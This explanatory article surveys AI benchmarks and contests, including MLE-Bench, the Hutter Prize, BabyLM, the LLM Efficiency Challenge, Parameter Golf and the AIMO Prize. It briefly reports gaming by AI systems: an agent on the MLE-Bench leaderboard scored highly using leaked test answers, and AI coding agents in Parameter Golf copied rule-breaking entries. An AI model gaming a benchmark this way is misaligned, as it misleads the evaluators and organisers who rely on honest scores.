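In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Werewolf tests a model's ability both to detect deception and to deceive, since it has to play both sides. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf at the time.

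Game Arena is hard to accept as independent, though Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls it that. Google owns the platform, helps to run it and makes the two leading models. It can't easily bias the result of a chess game, but the organisers choose the games, the models that take part and the instructions they receive. The ratings also only compare models with each other, so a model can lead the Werewolf table without being good at Werewolf by human standards, let alone at negotiating in an office.

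Kaggle Benchmarks has a broader scope, letting users write their own tests and run them on a range of models. In September 2026, DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with Kaggle in which people would compete to design the best test and write about the results. Five winners would share $2,500.

These tests are cheap and varied, and they can cover work that no company would sponsor a full contest on. But testing a closed model means sending it the questions, so by Sculley and colleagues' rule the test has leaked after its first run. The first results may be sound, but a higher score from next year's model would be harder to interpret.

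### AI agents as entrants

A Kaggle contest also tests the person who enters it. A good entrant has to explore the data, write code, train models, notice mistakes and decide what to try next. AI agents, language models that can run programs and act on the results, now do all of this.

Chan and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past Kaggle contests into *MLE-Bench*, a test of such agents for OpenAI. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers chose the contests from 586 candidates and sorted them by difficulty. An experienced engineer could produce a solution to each of 22 contests in under two hours, and would need more than ten hours for each of 15 others.

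Kaggle does not release the answers to its private test sets, so OpenAI divided each contest's published training data into a new training set and a new hidden test set. The agent typically gets 24 hours to read the original instructions, build a model and submit predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with people's scores in the original contest and awards a medal if the agent would have placed high enough. The main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

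| Date | Agent and language model | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 17.1% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 35.1% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | 70.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% |
| August 2026 | Praxist with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0% |

The first three figures come from the public *MLE-Bench* leaderboard. Huawei reports the fourth in *ScienceFlow* (2026), and the last two come from *Praxist* (2026), which compares the two systems on the same machines. In under two years, agents went from winning medals in about one contest in six to winning them in most.

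The exact order at the top is less informative because Praxist and Claude Code each attempted the set only once, while the benchmark's organisers recommend at least three runs. The organisers also suggest using a single mid-range graphics chip, but Praxist and Claude Code could run up to eight experiments at a time on much more powerful H100 chips. Praxist's run cost about $41 per contest and Claude Code's about $512.

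Praxist also selects its results in a way that Kaggle does not allow human entrants to. For each contest, it reports the highest official score among all the attempts that passed an integrity check. Picking the best result after scoring uses the private set as if it were public, so some of Praxist's lead may be luck.

Leakage affects the benchmark too. An agent called Disarray scored 77.8% in February 2026, but the leaderboard marks it as having used leaked test answers. The organisers list four contests whose files reveal answers. In one, entrants predict whether an online request for a free pizza will succeed, but the data includes a field for the giver's username. The organisers plan to fix these faults in a second version, because changing the current one would make existing scores incomparable with new ones.

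Even a clean medal won by an agent is not quite equivalent to one won by a person, because the hidden test set differs from the original and the agent can use software and published ideas that did not exist when people entered the contest. Medals also vary in difficulty. A bronze requires a finish in the top 10% of a large contest, but only the top 40% of one with fewer than 250 teams. In three of the contests, the median entrant scored almost as well as the winner, so a tiny improvement can earn a medal.

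*MLE-World* (2026) gives an example of how medals can mislead. One agent won gold in 11.8% of its attempts and another in 5.9%, but the second produced valid submissions far more often and placed, on average, 10.4 percentile points higher against the human entrants. The second agent would be the better choice for someone who wants dependable work.

Success on Kaggle's past contests may not carry over to more specialised ones. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test built from medical-imaging challenges, which require entrants to handle large, awkward scans and know some medicine. Kenia and colleagues ran three agents, including AIDE and R&D-Agent, with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, below practically every human expert. Agents have improved quickly since GPT-5, so the gap may well be smaller now. *Assembling Insights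 for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes another test, MLRC-Bench, which uses research competitions from machine-learning conferences but has only seven tasks.

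## The Hutter Prize: compression as a measure of intelligence

The Hutter Prize uses a test file that anyone can download, unlike the Netflix Prize and Kaggle, which depend on hidden answers. Entrants compete to compress the file, a large extract from Wikipedia, into as few bytes as possible without losing a single character. The program's size counts toward the score, so putting the text inside the program doesn't help.

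Marcus Hutter, who funds the prize, hopes it will encourage progress towards artificial general intelligence. In *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, he argues that intelligence is hard to define, but file sizes can be measured exactly. Prediction connects the two. An agent that predicts the world well can choose better actions, and a program that predicts text well can store it in less space.

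The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives an example from an article on web pages with some words removed. One missing word is the number of types of reference, just before a list of two. Anyone who understands the sentence and can count will fill in "two". A compressor that could do the same would need almost no space to store that word.

### From prediction to a shorter file

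If a predictor gives an outcome probability p and that outcome occurs, storing it takes −log₂ p bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two, and 1/100 takes about 6.6. Good predictors therefore make short files, because they usually assign high probabilities to the outcomes that occur.

A technique called arithmetic coding achieves these code lengths almost exactly. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on the string AIXI, the name of a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. The version below uses simpler probabilities and an alphabet of only A, I and X.

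The compressor starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1. Before each symbol, it divides the current range among A, I and X, in that order, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It then keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes next.

| Next symbol | Predicted probabilities of A, I and X | Range kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 bit |
| I | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 1 bit |
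| X | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1 bit |
| I | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 2 bits |

Every binary fraction that begins 0.01001 lies in the final range, so the compressor can store the string as the five bits 01001. The decompressor contains the same predictor. The number lies in A's half of the first range, so the decompressor writes A, makes the same prediction for the second symbol as the compressor did, and continues in this way.

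A predictor that always gave each symbol a probability of 1/3 would need 6.3 bits for this string, while one that always gave the correct symbol 90% would need only 0.6. A single bit can't be divided in storage, but in a long file the fractions add up, and rounding adds at most about two bits overall. Training a language model reduces this same number of bits, averaged over the training text, so it also trains a compressor.

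Hutter's choice of score comes from Solomonoff induction. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines the forecasts of every possible prediction program. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict badly then lose weight as the data comes in. As a result, Delétang and colleagues note, the ideal predictor needs at most as many bits to encode the data as any given program needs, plus the length of that program in bits.

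Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. But the guarantee suggests scoring a real predictor by adding the length of its program to the length of the compressed data. The digits of π show why this makes sense. A thousand of them look random, but a short program can calculate them all, and whoever finds it can also predict the next digit.

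### The rules and the payout

The original contest used the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. In February 2020 Hutter increased the text to the first billion bytes, a file called enwik9, and multiplied the prize fund by ten.

Hutter Prize entrants submit a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive, including any dictionaries or trained networks inside them. Neither program may use the internet, outside files or a graphics processor, and each can use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of temporary disk space. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), a contest for general-purpose compressors, has a similar memory limit of 8 GB.

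Each program must also finish in under 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a speed test called Geekbench 5. One core of the official test laptop scores about 1,427, so its limit is 49 hours. Hutter has some discretion over the limit. In 2021, when the formula was 50,000/T, one entry took 67 hours on a machine with a limit of 60. Hutter accepted it but warned that later entries would probably not get the same treatment (Hutter, 2021, *Re: HKCP Time*).

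The payout is

award = Z × (L − S)/L

where Z is the prize fund of €500,000, L is the previous record in bytes and S is the new total. The minimum award is 1% of Z, or €5,000, so an entry has to beat the record by at least 1%. In February 2024, for example, Kaido Orav's fx-cmix reduced the record from 114,156,155 bytes to 112,578,322. This was an improvement of 1.382%, and 1.382% of €500,000 is about €6,911, which is what Orav received.

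After an award, L falls to the new record but Z stays the same. Someone who halved the record three times would therefore receive €750,000, more than the nominal fund. Less ambitious winners have so far received:

| Date | Winner and program | Total size in bytes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100-million-byte file** | | | |
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | €3,416 |
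| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, decomp8 | 15,949,688 | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, phda9 | 15,284,944 | €2,085 |
| **Billion-byte file** | | | |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov, starlit | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar, fast cmix | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav, fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
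| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

Margaritov's award was larger than the formula would normally give because nobody had beaten the new baseline for nearly a year, and Hutter had temporarily relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day. The FAQ lists the award as €8,260, not €9,000.

In April 2026 the official list still ended with fx2-cmix, with no winner from 2025 or early 2026. But people were still working on entries. *cmix-obias*, a submission descended from fx2-cmix, includes a small neural network that its developer trained in advance. The network's parameters take up 23,002 bytes, so it has to shrink the compressed data by more than that to be worth including.

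Rhatushnyak won four times without releasing the source code, which made it hard for anyone else to catch up. Since 2020, winners have had to publish their code under an open licence, and the public gets at least 30 days to check an entry before Hutter pays. Each of the last two winners built on the previous winning program.

### How the leading program predicts

fx2-cmix is a context mixer, a program that combines many simple predictors. It works through the file one bit at a time. One predictor might look at the last few characters, another at the last few words and another at the cell above in a table. Each estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1.

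A small neural network called a mixer combines these estimates. It usually converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the results by weights, adds them up and converts the total back to a probability. If two predictors give 0.8 and 0.9, with weights of 0.6 and 0.7, the converted values are 1.39 and 2.20, their weighted sum is 2.37, and the combined probability is about 0.91. The combined estimate can be closer to certainty than either predictor's because the two may use different evidence. Once the actual bit is available, the program can increase the weights of predictors that were right and reduce the others.

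Context mixing resembles the blending that won the Netflix Prize, except that a context mixer keeps adjusting its weights as it reads the file. The decompressor makes the same adjustments in the same order, so the archive doesn't need to store the weights.

Much of the recent progress has come from fitting these programs more closely to Wikipedia. The notes for *fx-cmix* describe 30 main predictors and added contexts for links, quotations, tables and templates. Those for *fx2-cmix* list new language processing and a revised article order. Reordering can help because a program predicts an article better if it has recently read a similar one.

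The rules allow entries tailored to enwik9, even ones that fail on every other file. Hutter argues in the FAQ that the major gains will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text, since thousands of handwritten rules would take up space. Counting that space is a good defence against memorisation, but a program can still win thousands of euros by handling Wikipedia's templates well, without getting any better at understanding the articles.

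The record is also hard to interpret as a level of intelligence. Matt Mahoney, who helps run the prize, argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. He cites information theory founder Claude Shannon's estimate that written English contains about one bit of information per character. fx2-cmix uses about 0.89 bits per byte of enwik9, yet it can't hold a conversation. The comparison is rough because about a quarter of the file consists of links, tables and other formatting, which may be easier to predict than prose. Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits would correspond to a 75 MB file, so there may still be a lot of room for improvement.

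### When the model is bigger than the text

Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, tested large language models as compressors. They divided enwik9 into 2,048-byte pieces and used each model's predictions for arithmetic coding. They calculated the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with and without the model's own size, which they counted as two bytes per parameter.

| Compressor | Text alone | Text and model |
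|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Small language model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla compressed the text to about 83 MB, far below the prize record, although it had to compress each 2,048-byte chunk without using the text before it. But the model takes up 140 GB, so the compressed text and the model together were 140 times the size of the original file.

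The 83 MB figure may also overstate how well Chinchilla compresses new text, because its training data included Wikipedia. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for its results on other kinds of data. It compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. The best results from specialised formats were 58.5% for the photographs, using PNG, and 30.3% for the speech, using FLAC. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in each image or recording while compressing it.

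*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. It compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

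The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores fell in a perfectly straight line as bits per character rose. Within each of the three subjects, it was about −0.95. The relationship held across models with different designs and from different companies.

These impressive correlations are weaker evidence for the prize than they first appear. Huang and colleagues ignored the size of the models, arguing that it becomes negligible over enough text, so their result supports Hutter's link between prediction and ability but not the rule that excludes large models. The result also depends on the choice of text. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, so compressing Wikipedia well may reveal little about mathematical ability. They also tested only base models, because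 the further training that turns a model into an assistant makes it worse at compressing ordinary text.

### Is one gigabyte enough?

Hutter counts the program's size because otherwise someone could submit a one-gigabyte program that contained enwik9 and printed it from an empty archive. A hidden test set would prevent that trick, but Hutter points out that nobody could completely rule out leaks or contamination.

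Hutter limits the hardware because he wants to reward new algorithms, and more computing power improves compression even when the algorithm stays the same. The limits also keep down the cost of entering. One of the most successful entrants had to cycle about eight kilometres to use a computer with 512 MB of memory. Hutter estimates that if 5,000 people each spent €100 on extra memory, the total would equal the whole prize fund.

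Graphics processors raise another problem because they favour algorithms that do many identical calculations at once. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, argues that using a single general-purpose processor avoids the "hardware lottery", in which ideas succeed because they suit the available chips.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, accepts that the scoring rule is elegant but argues that it excludes the kind of model that has driven modern AI. If a new model is one terabyte larger than an old one and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings covered its extra size.

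Model size is an even bigger problem on enwik9, where a new entry must be smaller than about 109.7 MB in total. A larger model would lose even if it predicted every character perfectly. At two bytes per parameter, the size limit allows a pretrained model of at most about 55 million parameters. At the same precision, Chinchilla would have to compress roughly five terabytes of similar text to overtake fx2-cmix. Measuring a model's predictions takes much less text. Huang and colleagues found that their correlation for knowledge and common sense stopped improving after about three million characters.

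Hutter's answer is to train the network during compression. The program starts with an untrained network, predicts the next piece of text, stores the correction and then learns from that piece. The decompressor repeats the same training, so the archive must include the network's code but not its learned parameters.

Results in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* show that this works. The benchmark uses enwik9 without the prize's hardware limits and doesn't count the size of a separate compressor. Under these rules, fx2-cmix scores 110.4 MB, while nncp, a neural network that learns in this way, scores 107.3 MB. nncp can't win the prize because it uses a graphics processor.

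The hardware rules therefore exclude a compressor that is better by only about 3%. A network that has to learn English from a single gigabyte can't gain what Chinchilla gained from its much larger training set. Allowing graphics processors would change the leader, but it would not bring today's large models into the contest.

The essay proposes replacing the fixed file with future Wikipedia edits, which no model could have memorised. Entrants would receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them, so they wouldn't have to use computing power to relearn what the champion had already learned. Large models could then compete without being penalised for their size. But the organisers would have to run them on specialised chips, perhaps every month, whereas a laptop can check a Hutter Prize entry in a few days.

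## Conference challenges with fixed data, hardware or time

The Hutter Prize has kept nearly the same rules for twenty years. Research conferences run shorter contests, often for a single season, and the organisers can limit whichever resource they want to study. Two of the three contests below come from conferences. One limited the text a language model could learn from, and the other limited the hardware and time for training it. OpenAI ran the third, which limited training time and the size of the finished file.

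### How a conference runs a contest

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a competition track since 2017. It accepted 16 contests for 2026. Organisers submit a proposal of up to eight pages by mid-May, and specialists in machine learning and in running contests review it. The reviewers know who the organisers are because they also judge whether the team has enough experience. According to the call for proposals, accepted contests should start in June and end by late October. The organisers and entrants then discuss the results at a workshop in December.

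The NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers cover most of the dangers described earlier: leakage, contamination, overfitting to the leaderboard and unclear rules about which parts of the test stay hidden. Reviewers are also asked to consider whether limits on computing power or model size give poorer teams a fair chance. IJCNN's *Call For Competition Proposals*, from a conference on neural networks, strongly recommends a hidden final test and bars organisers and the students they supervise from entering.

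After a competition, the organisers can write a report and submit it either to the next year's NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets, which may reject it, or to a volume that guarantees acceptance after a light review. These reports are often more useful than a winner's account because they compare all the entries, including the failures.

These challenges usually offer little prize money. The best teams in the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge won an invitation to speak at the NeurIPS workshop. The organizers also gave 25 teams $500 each in computing credits from Amazon's cloud business, for experiments before the deadline. BabyLM, which limits the text used for training, publishes its entrants' papers and gives awards for the most interesting ones. One of its 2023 awards went to a careful study of a popular idea that mostly didn't work, which a large cash prize for the top score would not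 have rewarded.

### One model, one graphics card, one day

The LLM Efficiency Challenge ran from July to October 2023. Entrants chose an open-weight base model, one trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and had 24 hours to train it further on a single graphics card. One track used NVIDIA's 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, and the other used the A100, a data-centre card with 40 GB. The rules allowed open datasets but banned any text that ChatGPT had written.

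Memory was a serious constraint, since a 70-billion-parameter model normally takes up 140 GB. Leading entries used QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters, stores them at about four bits each and trains only a small set of added ones. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes using QLoRA to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on one A100 with 40 GB of memory. At four bits each, the frozen parameters need about 35 GB.

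The organisers tested entries on open tasks, which entrants knew about from the start, and hidden ones. *LLM efficiency challenge*, by Yang and Saroufim, lists six open tasks, including general knowledge and school arithmetic. The four hidden tasks covered ethics, harder mathematics, summaries of conversations, and telling cause from correlation, and counted for two-thirds of the final score.

On each task, an entry's score was its mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other entries that it won. The organisers combined the task scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any one task more than an ordinary average does. Win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

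In *Birbal*, Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh (2024) report the scores of the three best entries in the 4090 track, which their own system won. Birbal's win rates on the four hidden tasks were 0.38, 0.87, 0.75 and 0.55, and its hidden score was their geometric mean, 0.61.

| Entry | Open tasks (1/3) | Hidden tasks (2/3) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birbal | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Second place | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
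| Third place | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Jindal and his co-authors describe Birbal's lead as a performance improvement of more than 35% over second place. But a win rate depends on the other entries. Birbal solved only 12% of the mathematics problems, yet its win rate there was 0.75 because most of its rivals did worse.

### Choosing the right 200,000 examples

The organisers' analysis, *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025), found that none of the top entries used custom training code. The teams relied on standard open-source libraries and spent most of their effort on settings and data.

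Birbal's creators started with Mistral 7B, which was small enough to train on many examples in the time allowed. They calculated that in 24 hours they could go through 200,000 examples three times, 400,000 twice or 700,000 once. About half of the smallest set came from a public collection of over 1,600 tasks, which they cut to 463, partly by removing tasks in other languages. They measured how well Mistral did on each task before they trained it further. They dropped tasks with exact answers if its accuracy was very low, since a day might not be enough to learn them. They took more examples from the remaining tasks where it was less accurate. They also limited the data taken from the open tests, hoping to do better on the hidden ones.

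This seems to have worked, since the version with 200,000 examples ranked only 20th on the open tasks but first on the hidden ones. The two larger versions did not get past the open stage. But when the team later ran all three on every task, the 700,000-example version had the best or joint-best result on 10 of 22 hidden measures, compared with eight for the winner, so the open stage may have eliminated an equally good system.

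Scores on the open tasks barely predicted scores on the hidden tasks. Saroufim and colleagues found a correlation between the two of −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track. Some entries did well on the open tasks but performed at about chance on some hidden ones.

The organisers' main explanation is overfitting to well-known benchmarks, but they acknowledge that the two groups of tasks may have tested different skills. Selection may also have lowered the correlation, because only entries that had passed the open stage went on to the hidden tasks, and removing the weakest entries tends to reduce a correlation. Public and private scores agree much better in Kaggle contests, which isn't surprising because the questions usually come from the same source. The Efficiency Challenge was a harder test because it hid whole kinds of task.

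Each team supplied a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the software that its entry needed. More than half of these failed, mainly because teams had not specified library versions and newer versions had changed. The organisers had to repair many entries by hand. About 30% of entries were too slow to answer every question in the time allowed, and about 10% ran out of memory. Still, the organisers repeated the training of leading entries within the 24-hour limit, at an estimated cost of about $7 on a rented 4090 or $20 on an A100.

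### As many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits language models to roughly as many words of training data as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million words for the main track, Strict. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. By comparison, Llama 2 learned from about two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

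A model that learned well from so little text might help explain how children do it. Small experiments are also cheap enough for a university to run. More than half of the text the organisers supplied was speech, such as conversations and film subtitles, and about 40% of the text was suitable for children.

The 2023 test suite had three main parts:

- Half the score came from grammar. The model saw pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and had to give the correct one a higher probability.
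- Another 30% came from language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Entrants could train their models further on each task.
- The last 20% tested whether a model prefers rules of grammar to superficial patterns. In training, "The big dog barked" belongs to one group and "A dog barked" to another. The rule could be about adjectives or about the word "the". The model then has to classify "A big dog barked", which reveals the rule it has learned.

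The organisers released the third part and some of the grammar tests only two weeks before the deadline, to stop entrants from designing their models around them. No part required a model to write anything, so a model could win without being useful as a chatbot.

| Year | Text and award | Winner | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million and 10 million words | ELC-BERT | Each layer of the network gets a weighted mix of all earlier layers' outputs |
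| 2024 | 100 million and 10 million words | GPT-BERT | The model learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones |
| 2025 | 100 million words, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | The model learns by restoring text with varying amounts hidden |
| 2025 | 100 million words, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | Further training teaches a small model to follow instructions |
| 2025 | 10 million words, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Training concentrates on the words that are hardest to predict |
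| 2025 | 10 million words, human-likeness | MoEP | The network divides its work among specialised modules |

### Did a baby model beat Llama 2?

In 2023 ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall after training on 100 million words, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 0.71. Its lead came from the test of grammatical preferences, which made up 20% of the overall score. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 on that test and Llama 2 scored 0.26, which added 0.042 points to the overall difference, more than ELC-BERT's whole lead. Llama 2 was ahead on the language-understanding tasks, and the two were almost equal on grammar.

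The comparison also favoured small models. The organisers removed any question containing a word that appeared less than twice in the 10-million-word collection, so Llama 2 gained nothing from its larger vocabulary. They gave Llama 2 only a few examples of each language-understanding task in its prompt, whereas ELC-BERT was trained further on each task. The result supports the conclusion that a small model can learn a great deal of English grammar from 100 million words, but not that it knows as much as Llama 2.

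Training ELC-BERT also took more than 450 passes over the same text, or over 2,000 in the smaller track. Warstadt and his co-authors admitted that this was an implausible model of childhood and too expensive for many universities. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried some version of arranging the training text from easy to hard, which sounds much more like childhood, but mostly without consistent improvement.

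The same problem appeared in 2024. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained with more computation scored significantly better, even though the amount of text was fixed. GPT-BERT won the 100-million-word track with 75.7 points, while the best baseline model supplied by the organisers scored 64.8. Hardly any entry learned much about the world. On a new test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gives 50%, the best score was 58.4%.

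### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

For 2025, the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes through the text. They also began to measure human-likeness separately. One test checks whether people read more slowly the words to which a model assigns low probability. Another compares how models and people form the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed".

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed progress. In the 100-million-word track, the winning scores were 58.4 on language tasks and 20.4 on human-likeness. The organisers had retrained several versions of GPT-BERT under the new limit as baselines, and their best scores were higher, at 63.0 and 26.5. Lucas Charpentier, who had helped to design both earlier winners, was now an organiser, so entrants were in effect being compared with the strongest past competitor.

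Entrants did better with 10 million words. The winner on language tasks scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline, and MoEP scored 31.5 on human-likeness, compared with 19.8 for the best baseline. Models that did better on language tasks did not always do better on human-likeness. AMLM-Hard-Decay scored only 8.4 on human-likeness, while a close variant, AMLM-Hard, scored 26.7 and was only 0.3 points lower on language tasks.

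Computing power was no longer clearly related to scores in either text-only track. The organisers wanted this, but a cap also makes entries use more similar amounts of computing power, so any relationship is harder to see.

BabyLM's 2026 rules keep the ten-pass limit and add a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. One entrant's model page on FriendliAI lists an average score of about 45 to 47 in that track, compared with 38.9 for the best baseline. The entrant reported this score at the time of submission, so it is not evidence of a final ranking.

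A separate contest applied the idea to Chinese alone. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that BabyDragon-v4 came first overall and in the track on Chinese characters, while two other systems won the tracks on language understanding and human-like processing. All three winners fill in missing words using the text on both sides, as BERT does, but a model that only predicts the next word came third overall.

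### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 MB, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The score was the number of bits the model needed per byte of text from a fixed sample of web pages. A lower score was better, as in the Hutter Prize, but the model's size was capped and didn't count towards the score.

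The contest offered no cash prize, but entrants could apply for a share of $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI hoped to find people to hire. The contest's terms nevertheless describe the leaderboard as "for entertainment purposes only". According to documentation on Mintlify, a new record had to beat the old one by a minimum margin, which discouraged people from submitting tiny improvements that might be luck.

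The best verified score fell from 1.224 to 1.058 bits per byte, a reduction of 13.6%. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the entrants' methods. Many entrants stored parameters at lower precision. A 16 MB file holds about 8 million parameters at 16 bits each, but about 32 million at four bits. One entrant ran the text through some layers twice, which adds computation without adding many parameters to the file. Another trained the model on test passages, but only after it had predicted them, so the answers were not available in advance.

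More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, and most of them mentioned using AI coding agents. The agents made experiments easier to run, but they also copied high-scoring entries that had broken the rules, producing more invalid entries. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, so OpenAI built an AI tool to flag those that needed human review. OpenAI also reran every entry on the record leaderboard.

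### What each limit measures

| Contest | Main limit | What entrants could still use freely | What a good score mainly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 10 or 100 million words | Before 2025, any number of passes through the text | Sample efficiency: learning from little text |
| LLM Efficiency Challenge | One graphics card for 24 hours | A model that someone else had already trained | Engineering: choosing data and settings well |
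| Parameter Golf | 16 MB and ten minutes on eight chips | Any number of experiments before the final run | Compactness: fitting good predictions into a small file |

Entrants tend to make up for the limited resource by using more of whatever is unrestricted. BabyLM's early winners made up for limited text with computing power, so their scores reflect more than sample efficiency. The Efficiency Challenge counted one day of training but not the far greater amount of computing used to create Mistral or Llama 2. Parameter Golf also limits time, so its best model is not necessarily the best that could fit into 16 MB. Running-time limits in mathematics contests such as the AIMO Prize are different because they apply to answering questions, not to training.

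Evidence that these results hold at larger scale is uneven. It is strongest for low-precision fine-tuning, which Park and colleagues used on a model ten times the size of Birbal. Parameter Golf's entrants also borrowed methods for shrinking parameters, such as GPTQ, that researchers had developed for much larger models.

ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT each won with both 10 million and 100 million words, so their designs still worked with ten times as much text. The contest can't test them beyond that. It also can't test how well a method preserves in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the instructions. Charpentier and his co-authors found that this ability did not develop reliably with so little text, and they cite research in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. OpenAI's report gives no results from larger models for Parameter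 Golf's newer ideas, such as repeating layers, and methods that save space in a 16 MB file may be of little use when there is room for a hundred billion parameters.

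## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets created the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize to encourage people to develop a publicly shared model that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points for a full written proof. The $5 million grand prize is for a model that reaches the gold-medal standard, and progress prizes on Kaggle, with harder problems each time, are meant to lead up to it.

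The progress prizes are easier than the IMO in one important way, because a program only has to give a whole number as its answer. In the third round the number could be anything from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess was very unlikely to be right, but a program could still get full marks with faulty reasoning.

### Three rounds

| Year | Level of the problems | Best score out of 50 | Typical or winning method |
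|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | School contests below IMO level | 29 (winner, private set) | A 7-billion-parameter model that writes code and votes among 48 attempts |
| 2025 | National olympiads | 34 (winner, private set) | A 14-billion-parameter model that votes among up to 12 attempts |
| 2026 | Up to IMO level | 46 (top leaderboard score) | A 117-billion-parameter model that votes among about 8 attempts |

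The scores understate the progress, since the problems got harder each year.

Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* describes the 2024 winner, NuminaMath 7B TIR. TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and running Python code to test small cases or do calculations that would be impractical by hand. Numina also released a collection of 860,000 competition problems with worked solutions, which later teams could train on.

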